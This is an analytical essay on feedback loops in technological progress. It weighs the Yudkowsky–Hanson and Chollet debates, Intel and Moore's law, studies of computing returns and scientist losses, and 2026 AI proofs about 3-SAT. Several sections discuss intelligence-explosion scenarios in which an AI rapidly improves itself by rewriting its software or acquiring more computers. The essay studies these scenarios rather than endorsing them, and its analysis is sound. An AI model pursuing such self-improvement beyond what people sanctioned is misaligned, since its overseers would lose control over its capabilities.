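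New code also has to be integrated with everything else, which held Anthropic's engineers back for a while. They merged so much code that the system storing it struggled to cope, even after the company had set up several hundred copies to share the load. According to Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, seven engineers built a replacement, a code review tool and several related systems, and moved the company over to them, all in five months, while the amount of code merged each day rose tenfold. The engineers had AI tools, and their work removed much of the obstacle. A comparable project at Google took more than four years, though it was harder in some ways.

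By February 2026, GitHub's engineers had concluded that they needed to plan for 30 times their current scale, and the site had a series of failures in the first half of the year, according to TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot desktop released amid reliability and pricing concerns*.

Old programs are also difficult to add to because other teams rely on things the programs happen to do, and because some of what the developers know never gets written down. An agent that reads only the code can therefore make a change that works on its own but breaks something elsewhere. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, recommends finding these hidden constraints before writing anything, which is slow work that writing code faster doesn't speed up.

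Software development also includes deciding what to build. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, told Observer in *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026) that creating software takes more than generating code. He has a commercial interest in saying so, because he sells a platform for the rest of the work, but his claim fits the difference between Bun and the browser. When code takes little effort to write, some of these decisions become easier, because a team can build several versions and keep the best. Engineer's Codex describes a week of such experiments, on ideas that had not been worth the time before, that produced several improvements to a widely used agent.

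Finally, people have to want the software. By 2026, tools that write code from plain-language requests had produced more than 25 million apps, according to a figure that Observer quotes, but people have no more time to use apps than before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding on downloads fits this explanation, though new apps may also take time to find users.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure because they miss improvements to programs people already have. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version of Bun ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. Claude Code started 10 per cent faster on Linux after switching to the new version, but Sumner wrote that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". A million lines of new code gave most users the same program with fewer crashes.

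## Whether better tools speed up the making of better tools

Claude Code runs on Bun, so when Claude rewrote Bun it improved a program that it uses itself. This feedback loop is very weak. Starting up is a tiny part of an agent's work, so making Bun start 10 per cent faster should not make the next rewrite 10 per cent quicker. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Tyler argued about whether the much larger loop between computers and the people who design them is any stronger.

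### One bond, or compound interest

Their exchange ran alongside a longer online debate about how quickly AI might improve itself, which Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky summed up Tyler's position as the claim that Moore's law is already self-reinforcing, because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied that he hadn't said quite that but would happily defend something close to it. He thought Moore's law came from repeated self-improvement, with each generation's developments helping to speed up the next.

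Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, replied with a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After a lecture on compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, which is a loop of a kind, but his total earnings after t years rise only from 100,000 × t dollars to 100,500 × t.

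Interest compounds only if an investor keeps reinvesting it. If he holds bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, his holding grows by 4 per cent a year and doubles about every eighteen years.

Yudkowsky wrote the difference as an equation. Let y be the total progress so far and t the time. Without feedback, progress depends only on how much time has passed:

y = F(t)

With feedback, the same function gives the speed of progress, and what goes into it is the progress already made:

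dy/dt = F(y)

Here dy/dt is the rate at which y rises. The friend's salary gives y = At, a straight line. The feedback version is dy/dt = Ay, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(At). Feedback doesn't always produce explosive growth, because progress stays slow if F is flat or has a ceiling. Yudkowsky compared a self-compiling compiler, which speeds itself up only once, to the single bond.

The story also gives a way to measure feedback. Suppose the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. The windfall makes no lasting difference to his income if he buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, but it raises his income permanently if he always invests half of any money he finds. A small addition like this shows how much an input matters, which Vinding's removal of whole technologies does not.

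### Intel with the wrong computers

Yudkowsky then applied the test to Intel. He imagined its engineers using only computers from 1998, ten years out of date, or using computers from 2018, sealed in black boxes so that nobody could copy the technology. If chip design depended entirely on computing power, he reasoned, the 2018 machines might make Moore's law run ten times as fast, with a doubling every 1.8 months.

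He guessed that the doubling time would change only slightly, from eighteen months to nineteen with the old computers and to seventeen with the new ones. As far as he knew, computing power did not limit Intel's research, and he supposed that the company spent far less on it than on salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from people who had.

His guess implies that each doubling of computer power speeds up progress by a little less than 1 per cent. Computers that double in power every eighteen months become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years, and this hundredfold improvement would speed up progress by 6 per cent. If nothing else changed, the doubling time would shrink by about a month every decade and reach zero after about 175 years. So a weak loop can have the same mathematical form as an explosive one and still have no noticeable effect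 within a working life.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips from their own factories. Human brains run at a fixed speed, but these engineers would think twice as fast whenever chips became twice as fast. He also assumed that the rest of the population ran on the same chips, buying the products and financing the factories, and that robots sped up to match.

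The first doubling takes eighteen months. After it, the engineers get through eighteen months of work in nine months of calendar time, so the second doubling takes nine months and the third takes four and a half:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The tenth doubling takes about a day, and all the doublings together take 36 months, by which time computers would be infinitely fast. If chips improved smoothly instead of in jumps, computers would reach infinite speed in about 26 months. In Yudkowsky's notation, y is now the time the engineers have experienced, and dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), reaches infinity at time C.

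He didn't believe in the infinity, since the laws of physics don't allow it, and he called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". Ordinary obstacles would still take the software engineers as much of their own time to overcome. If chips were going to stagnate for ten years before a breakthrough, the software engineers would also need ten years of work to make it, but if they thought 64 times as fast as people do, those years would pass in less than two months. If someone gave them chips from six doublings ahead, their progress would become 64 times as fast, whereas Yudkowsky expected better computers to save Intel's human engineers about one month in eighteen.

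Past data on Moore's law can't show whether doublings depend on calendar time or on time spent thinking. As long as everyone thinks at human speed, one doubling per eighteen calendar months is also one doubling per eighteen months of thought.

The example lends considerable support to the whole-systems view, because Yudkowsky had to speed up the robots and the customers along with the engineers to get his runaway series. If the factories had stayed at their ordinary speed and taken just two months of each doubling, no doubling could ever have taken less than two months, however fast the engineers thought.

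### Answers from Intel and from Tyler

A reader who signed himself Jed commented on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He had worked at Intel, including two years running an AI laboratory in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods. In his experience, progress sped up roughly in proportion to computing power. Engineers find a chip's slow paths by simulating its physics, and the better the simulation, the less safety margin they have to leave. Yudkowsky had suggested that a company stuck with old computers could buy more of them. Jed thought this wouldn't work well, because few people could write programs that spread one job efficiently over many processors, and such programs were even harder to change.

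When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Jed guessed that the same designers could get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Jed had never been a process designer, so he assumed, very conservatively, that more computing power would not improve that process. Hundreds of slightly different versions of the same chip would be of little use to Intel, so he expected the company to use the extra computing power for much more radical designs. With hundreds of times less computing power, he thought Intel would have had to become extremely cautious.

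Jed's answer is better evidence than Yudkowsky's guess because Jed had done the work, but it contradicts the guess less than it first seems to. Moore's law is about the number of transistors, and Jed assumed no effect on that number. He thought the effect on design was enormous, and design determines what the transistors are good for.

Yudkowsky's assumption about manufacturing is also less accurate now. Correcting the masks is part of manufacturing, and a lack of computing power held back inverse lithography. The right answer to his test is therefore probably larger now than it was in 2008.

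Another reader objected to the view that computing power set Intel's pace. By 2008 individual processors had almost stopped getting faster, and manufacturers were putting more of them on each chip. If Intel's engineers relied on fast single processors, Moore's law should soon have slowed. If they learned to use many processors at once, Intel could buy as many as it liked, and Moore's law should have sped up. Software for many processors would have had to improve at exactly the right rate to keep the trend steady, which would be quite a coincidence.

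Tyler also expected the Intel test to show a small effect, but he called it "the wrong sum". Intel's chips help the people who write design software, design screens and keyboards, and put useful material on the internet, and Intel's staff then use all of it. Measuring the whole loop would require giving everybody better computers. Tyler is right that the Intel test leaves these gains out. But Intel shares them with every other industry, and they reach Intel slowly, along with everything else the world economy produces, so the loop would be hard to tell apart from ordinary economic growth.

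In 2013 another reader restated Tyler's objection in a form that Tyler accepted. The reader argued that Yudkowsky's calculation treats past engineers as if they had always worked at one speed. Improving computers kept making them more productive, so the historical doubling time already includes the loop, and there is no reason to expect the same loop to push progress above the old trend. This is a sound warning against counting the loop twice, but it doesn't apply to engineers who are themselves software. Thinking has never sped up along with chips, so no past trend can include that effect.

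### How a strong loop can produce steady growth

Even if better computers help engineers design computers, the doubling time need not keep shrinking. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that designing each generation of computers in the same amount of time takes twice as much computing power as designing the one before.

Suppose that designing a chip takes 1,000 hours of simulation. The next chip is twice as complex and would take 2,000 hours on the same machines, but the new machines are twice as fast, so it also takes 1,000 hours, as does every chip after it. Jed remembered that at Intel, design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex.

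In this example the loop is very strong by Yudkowsky's own test. If the engineers had to keep their old computers, the next three designs would take two, four and eight times as long. Yet progress is perfectly steady. A steady trend is therefore no evidence that the loop is weak, and a strong loop is no reason to expect progress to accelerate soon, since that happens only if tools improve faster than the work gets harder.

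Yudkowsky suggested another explanation for the steady trend. If customers care equally about each doubling, Intel may spend just enough to deliver the next one on time. Moore's law would then reflect what buyers will pay for, and the feedback from better tools to better chips would have little to do with it. Both explanations could be partly true, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

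*The Curve of Capability* argues that a noticeable gain requires doubling the input, in chips and almost everywhere else. One reader objected that better methods often make more difference than faster machines. His example was a 129-digit number that mathematicians had published as a code-breaking challenge. By one estimate, finding its two factors would take about 10¹⁵ years, but others found them within two decades, largely because they had new algorithms.

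Naam gives a mathematical reason to expect a loop to fade. Even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules need about four times as much computing for a molecule twice the size. Suppose that designing a mind is similar, so that making a mind twice as capable takes four times as much work. Naam imagines an AI twice as capable as the entire team that built it. It can do twice as much work as the team did, which lets it build a successor √2 times as capable as itself, a gain of 41 per cent. The successor's advantage over its own maker is only 1.41, and the square root of that is 1.19, so the next gain is 19 per cent. After that come 9 per cent and 4 per cent, and the gains multiply up to

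2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

so the AI never becomes more than twice as capable as it was at the start.

This ceiling depends on Naam's unstated assumption that every generation has the same amount of time and begins its design from nothing. Engineers rarely work like that. If each AI adds to the work of earlier ones, the same fourfold rule gives capabilities of 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and 8.6 in successive rounds. The gains are then nearly equal, and capability has no ceiling. That still isn't an explosion, so Naam's main conclusion holds if the fourfold rule is right. But he borrows the rule from chemistry by analogy. If doubling a mind's capability took only twice the work, growth would be exponential, and if it took less, the growth rate itself would rise.

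Naam's other evidence is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant. This evidence deserves more weight than the square roots because it comes from a real feedback loop, but it shows only that better tools and harder problems have roughly balanced in one industry.

### Chollet's bottlenecks and Yudkowsky's reply

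In 2017 Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and Yudkowsky answered it point by point that year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. Chollet held that people's ability to solve problems lies mainly in their shared tools, not in their brains. He concluded that people have long been using better tools to make better tools, and that better brains would change this process no more than earlier aids to intelligence did.

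Chollet gave two reasons why using better tools to make better tools doesn't lead to runaway progress. When one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. In science, for example, researchers train for longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge grows. He also thought that progress had been linear, since physics arguably advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

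Yudkowsky replied that "a positive feedback loop" is too broad a category. It includes the neutrons in an atomic bomb, and the existence of slow loops doesn't make a fast one impossible. He also argued that because world output has grown exponentially, every necessary input must have either kept up or become unnecessary. People find ways around bottlenecks, he said, which is why the economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200.

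This is a good answer to Chollet's claim that no real system can grow exponentially, but a poor answer to his claim about science, because output also rises when more people and machines do things that everybody already knows how to do. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has looked linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to slow a single unified mind.

He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed all that human players had learned. This shows that one system can surpass a whole civilisation at a task. But the program could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer, and hardly any technology can be developed that way.

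Chollet claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster, inside a simulated world that contains computers. He guessed that progress might become only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller experiments. He also guessed that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold.

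In the earlier debate Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky never said where a "fractional" effect ends and a "tremendous" one begins. The guesses are easier to compare if each of them is converted into the effect of a single doubling:

| Guess | Change in the input | Change in the speed of progress | Effect of one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008: Intel's computers | About 100 times | 6 per cent faster | 0.9 per cent faster |
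| Yudkowsky, 2017: AI researchers' processors | 1,000 times | At most 5 times as fast | At most 17 per cent faster |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: AI researchers' speed of thought | 1,000 times | 50 times as fast | 48 per cent faster |
| Jed, 2008: computers for designing a chip | Hundreds of times | Hundreds of times as fast | Twice as fast |

These are all guesses, and Jed's covers only chip design, not manufacturing. Yudkowsky's figures allow for a much stronger loop in AI research than he had expected at Intel, which makes sense because AI researchers run their experiments on computers. His figures also don't fully support either view. In them, researchers' thinking matters most, but a thousandfold increase in it gives only a fiftyfold increase in progress, because something else starts to run short.

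### Kurzweil's shrinking doubling times

Naam and Chollet both say the loop has produced no acceleration, but Kurzweil disagrees. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he describes a graph of how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on 49 famous calculating machines of the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributes this to his law of accelerating returns, under which any kind of evolution, including technology's, keeps improving its own means of evolving.

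If tools improved faster than the work got harder, we would expect the doubling time to shrink. Kurzweil's figures imply that the pace of improvement tripled while computers improved by a factor of a few million, so the pace rose about 5 per cent with each doubling. That is much more than Yudkowsky's guess for Intel. But the 5 per cent includes the effects of all causes, such as growth in the number of people working on computers, so the part due to better tools must be smaller.

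The acceleration also did not continue as Kurzweil expected. He forecast that by around 2020 a $1,000 computer would perform 20,000 trillion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. A graphics card that cost about $700 that year performed around 30 trillion, several hundred times fewer. He had foreseen that transistors would stop shrinking around 2019, but he expected new technologies, such as circuits built in thousands of layers, to continue the trend. Nvidia's decision to redesign six chips at once suggests that gains have become much harder to achieve.

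### Engelbart's team as a test

In posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson noted that tools that help to make other tools can form a circle, with one aiding a second, the second a third, and the third the first. When the circle is short and the help is strong, all the tools in it may improve quickly for a while. But these bursts usually run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

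Hanson then asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to spend millions pushing a set of tools through such a burst and to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Engelbart's laboratory, where he thought the conditions were close to ideal. Engelbart had seen earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for people who work with information, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson wrote that the team's tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

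Hanson thought Engelbart's ideas were good enough, and that even a glimpse of modern software would have made little difference. A useful tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community that builds and uses it. So a small team can't get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools.

Yudkowsky argued that the human brain limited how much Engelbart's tools could speed up further work. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into fighting the typewriter, easier cutting and pasting would make writers 2 per cent more productive instead of the 20 per cent he expected, because the brain still has to come up with the sentences and arguments. On this view, Engelbart's tools raised productivity too little to produce many further improvements. Yudkowsky accepted part of Hanson's point, because a group that creates only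 1 per cent of the technology it uses gains very little from its own improvements. If it becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress rises by only 0.5 per cent.

Hanson's explanation fits the whole-systems view and Yudkowsky's fits the researcher-centred one. Both predict that a small team with better tools will stay roughly level with the rest of the world, so Engelbart's experience doesn't favour either one. It is also a single case, and a laboratory that loses its funding might have failed for reasons unrelated to its tools.

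Yudkowsky would expect a team of AI programs to succeed where Engelbart failed, because the team could improve the programs that do its thinking. Hanson would still expect it to need everybody else's small insights.

### How much computing power has contributed

Most of the numbers so far have been guesses. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the effect of computing power on five kinds of work. For each, they collected data on the performance of the best systems over the years and the computing power those systems used, then calculated how closely the two were correlated.

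| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 rating points | 88 per cent |
| Go programs | 246 rating points | 49 per cent |
| Temperature forecasts, three to seven days ahead | Errors about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73 to 94 per cent |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 87 per cent |
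| BP's exploratory offshore oil wells | 43 percentage points more successes | 85 per cent |

(In both games, a player with a 200-point lead should score about three points out of every four.)

In every field, each tenfold increase in computing power added a fixed amount of performance, so exponential growth in computing produced only steady gains. For example, the computing power used by chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year between 1957 and 2019, while their ratings rose by about 38 points a year. Chollet and Yudkowsky's dispute over whether progress is linear or exponential may therefore depend partly on what they measured.

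Thompson and colleagues contrast this pattern with standard economic models, which usually assume that returns diminish more slowly. A later summary, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2023), describes the same finding as consistent with economic theory. Both report the same measurements, which show diminishing returns.

While computing power doubled every eighteen months, a weather service could have ten times as much after five years without spending more. Once chips stop getting cheaper, ten times the computing power costs ten times the money, so Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow.

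Computing power "explains" these percentages of the variation in performance only in the sense that the two rose together. Almost anything else that grew steadily over the same decades, such as the number of programmers or the quality of their methods, would also correlate well with performance. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' own experiments. American weather forecasters, for example, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such experiments are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 94 per cent of the improvement.

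Some of the figures also rest on little data. The protein figure covers only five systems, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that the researchers read reported the computing power used. The oil figure covers only BP. Thompson and colleagues meant to include three other companies, but they found too little data for two and didn't trust the data for the third. They also adjusted the oil figure for time, because oil gets harder to find as companies use up the easy sites.

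In chess, computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation, but better programming must have contributed far more than the remaining 12 per cent. A modern chess program running on an ordinary personal computer from 1994 would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, according to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in a game in 1996, was a supercomputer. The 88 per cent figure therefore includes much of the effect of better programming, because faster computers arrived at the same time.

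None of the five fields makes computers, so these figures are weak evidence about the short loop inside chip design. They are better evidence about Tyler's longer loop, in which computers help with many kinds of work and some of the benefit feeds back into computing. They suggest that computers help a lot, but that each further gain takes ten times as much computing as the last.

According to *The Curve of Capability*, the strongest Go programs of the 1990s relied on hand-written knowledge, and some of them played no better on a faster computer. That changed in 2006, when programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random. From then on, a faster computer let a program play out more games in the same time, which improved its judgment and made it a stronger player.

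## The case that human researchers set the pace

Faster computers did little for the Go programs of the 1990s until programmers thought of a better method. Supporters of the researcher-centred view think most technology works this way. Machines may do nearly all the labour, but the pace depends on how often somebody has a good idea. They can point to the large gap between people and other apes, what happened when German universities lost their scientists, and the fact that people still choose which problems to solve.

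### People and chimpanzees

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky wrote that a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a person does in one, although its skull holds about a quarter as much. Nor can it do in 100 years what a person does in 95, although the two species share about 95 per cent of their genetic material. He was comparing years of work, but the argument extends to tools. Chimpanzees given Intel's offices and factories, with every program and machine working, would never produce a chip. They would have the same tools as Intel's engineers, so the difference would have to lie in their minds.

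Yudkowsky used the comparison to separate several ways of adding brainpower to a project. It can have more, faster, larger or better-designed minds, and he held that these don't scale in the same way. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. If he is right, the effects of hiring more researchers are a poor guide to the effects of having smarter ones.

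Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much a mind gains by working on the design of minds. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of other atoms. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. So growth depends on how soon each round follows the last, as well as on how much each round adds.

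Yudkowsky described what might happen in each range of k once AIs work on improving AI:

- *Fizzle* (k below 1): each gain takes exponentially more work. Suppose that a million units of work bring a gain equal to the logarithm of a million, which is 6. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the gain to about 6.0000026, and the process has in effect stopped. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would then achieve only slightly more than one.
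- *Combustion* (k slightly above 1): AIs join an economy that already grows by reinvesting, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who forecast that the world economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- *Explosion* (k well above 1, with quick rounds): an AI improves itself by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

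His case for an explosion rests partly on fossils. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to become exponentially harder to produce. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, and it doesn't show whether engineers would find the same steps easy.

The chimpanzee comparison has the same defect as imagining 1950 without combustion engines. It shows that Intel's progress depends on human intelligence, but not how much faster that progress would be if its engineers were 10 per cent cleverer. People and chimpanzees also differ in more than problem-solving. Chimpanzees have no language, and a person who grew up with nobody to learn from would not design chips either. On Muthukrishna and Henrich's account of collective brains, people owe much of their ability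 to learning from many others.

### The same brains for 20,000 years

Whole-systems writers answer that human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, as Vinding points out, yet people have gone from stone blades to Rubin. They argue that something other than the brain must account for the change.

This is a good answer to the claim that better brains produced past progress, but a weaker one to the claim that minds limit progress. If fertiliser raises a field's yield tenfold, the field's size explains none of the increase. But land may still be what the farmer most lacks, and a second field would still double the harvest. Likewise, brains could have stayed the same for 20,000 years, and more of them could still be what research needs most.

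Far more thinking also goes on now. Perhaps a few million people were alive 20,000 years ago, and about eight billion are alive today. None of those few million could read or did research for a living, whereas millions now train for years and then do research full-time. The total amount of trained thinking could therefore explain progress over the whole period without any improvement in brains. The lack of improvement in brains does count against Vinding's Model 1, but less than it seems to, because education adds to the abilities people are born with.

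But the growth in the number of researchers was partly a product of technology. Farming fed the extra people, tractors and fertiliser let most of them leave the land, and printing made their training cheaper, so technology deserves some of the credit for the progress researchers made. More researchers also don't guarantee faster progress, since the research effort behind Moore's law rose steeply while the rate of doubling did not.

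Yudkowsky also starts from the premise that human brains have stayed the same, but he draws the opposite conclusion. People made all their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the algorithms their brains run. An AI could do all of these things, so he expected it to advance much faster than people have. Recorded history can neither support nor refute this, because it contains no period in which minds improved while tools stayed the same. The closest case is in the fossil record, where brains grew greatly over two million years while stone tools changed very slowly. This counts against expecting better minds to bring quick progress, though there were also very few people then to share an invention.

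### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

A fairer test would take away a little of each input and compare the effects. Something close to this happened at German and Austrian universities between 1933 and 1945. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, so some departments lost many staff and others lost hardly any. Later, Allied bombing destroyed some departments' facilities and missed others.

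Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used the Nazi dismissals and the wartime bombing to measure what scientists and facilities contribute. Good departments attract both good scientists and good equipment, so an ordinary comparison of departments could not separate their effects. But the Nazis did not dismiss people for doing poor research, and bombers did not target productive laboratories, so any later difference in output is probably due to what the department lost.

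When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, measured across departments, and the decline persisted in the long run. When it lost 10 per cent of its facilities, its output fell by 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found a similar pattern in a current war, where the loss of people was the main reason Ukrainian research output had fallen.

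This is the best historical evidence for the researcher-centred view, but it doesn't quite measure what sets the pace of science. Losing scientists did more lasting damage than losing laboratories, which shows that scientists are harder to replace, since a government can rebuild a laboratory in a few years. Many of the dismissed scientists also kept working in other countries, so German output fell by more than world output, which is what matters for the pace of technology.

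The finding about equipment depends on the type of equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods, break-ins and similar events at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding any in which people were hurt. They matched each of 244 laboratory heads who had lost equipment or materials with a similar scientist elsewhere who had not.

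The affected scientists published 16 per cent fewer papers and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. The number of papers in the top 5 per cent for quality fell about twice as much as the number in the bottom half. Scientists who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment were virtually unaffected, as were colleagues in the same department whose laboratories escaped damage.

The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, specimens and specially bred animals. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only replaceable equipment recovered within about two years, and some in very old laboratories became more productive with the replacements. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think this explains why their results differ from Waldinger's. A university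 department can recover by buying new equipment and hiring new people, but an individual scientist can't easily redo 14 years of work.

The Santa Cruz strains partly support both views. They were a tool, and losing them slowed the research even though the scientist was unharmed. But they were valuable mainly because of the time a scientist had put into them. The same is true of much software, and when a tool is a person's stored work, dividing the credit between the two is rather arbitrary.

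Research that relies on heavy computing differs from the research both studies examined. Computers are equipment that anyone can buy, so a laboratory that lost a tenth of them in a fire would probably recover soon. A permanent shortage could do more harm, but neither study measured one. By Thompson and colleagues' figures for chess, a program with a tenth less computing power would play about 11 rating points worse, a barely noticeable difference, while one with a thousandth of the computing power would play more than 700 points worse. Computing budgets can differ a thousandfold, but departments' staff numbers rarely do. So Waldinger's result is a good reason to protect scientists in a crisis, but weak evidence that computing power matters little to a modern AI laboratory.

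### Inventions made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both worked out a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas argued that any large population has enough able people that somebody was going to build a steamboat once boats and steam engines existed. The timing of an invention would then depend on existing knowledge and tools rather than on which exceptional people happened to be alive.

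Some of the pairs of inventors on the list made things that were only roughly alike, and a list of duplicates can't show how many inventions had a single inventor. But the list also misses many near-duplicates, because people usually drop a problem when they hear that somebody else has solved it.

Duplicate discoveries are stronger evidence against the importance of particular people than against the importance of researchers in general. Suppose that an average of two people would independently find each idea that is ready for discovery, and that the number varies at random, so that some ideas occur to nobody and others to several people. Researchers would then find about 86 per cent of the ideas, including the 59 per cent that more than one person would find. With a tenth fewer researchers, the share found would fall to about 83 per cent, and with half as many, to 63 per cent. Losing any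 one person hardly matters in this example, but losing many does, and each additional researcher adds less than the one before. A department that lost its best chemist in 1933 could suffer for decades while chemistry as a whole lost little, because people elsewhere made most of the same discoveries.

The inventors in the most striking recent duplicate were AI models. It concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to find a setting of n switches that obeys every rule on a list, where each rule is about three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method needs a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to n. On 16 October 2026, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each disproved it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna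 inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

Geekweek called the two proofs almost identical, but Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, found that the methods behave quite differently. Ogburn and Thomas could easily have explained the coincidence, since both models had presumably learned from much the same published work. But people had been reading that work for years without finding a proof. Unless some very recent result had just made the proof possible, the missing ingredient was a mind able to find it, and two companies got one at about the same time.

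### Choosing the problems

Researchers also decide which problems are worth working on, and a defender of the researcher-centred view can argue that these choices set the pace. So far, people have kept roughly this role when working with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do, and the AI makes most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of the AI with each instruction. Mathematics in 2026 is a harder test for this view, because AI solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

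On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt each. Mathematicians can attempt only a limited number of problems in a career, so they need good judgement about which ones they can solve. The manuscripts suggest that this judgement matters less when a model can attempt thousands. They also suggest that mathematics already had plenty of good problems but lacked the thinking needed to solve them.

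The exponential time hypothesis is better evidence for the value of human questions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's models found the core of the method with no human input. But Impagliazzo and Paturi had asked the question, and by Anthropic's estimate more than 800 papers had relied on their hypothesis. It organised a field for a quarter of a century even though it was false. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years but could not disprove it.

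People then had to decide what to assume instead. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, turned to a hypothesis from 1990 that still seems plausible. They proved it equivalent to a weaker assumption than ETH, namely that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. They also showed that researchers can still prove other problems hard in much the usual way, though with somewhat weaker conclusions.

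Majdoddin asked the more practical question of how large a puzzle has to be before the new method beats the old ones. For one simple class of puzzles, Anthropic's method started to win at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules. He lowered that to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His paper is dated four days after Anthropic's. He chose the questions, picked among the possible directions and decided on every statement, but he needed Claude models to work that fast. They searched the literature, developed the proofs, ran the calculations and drafted the text.

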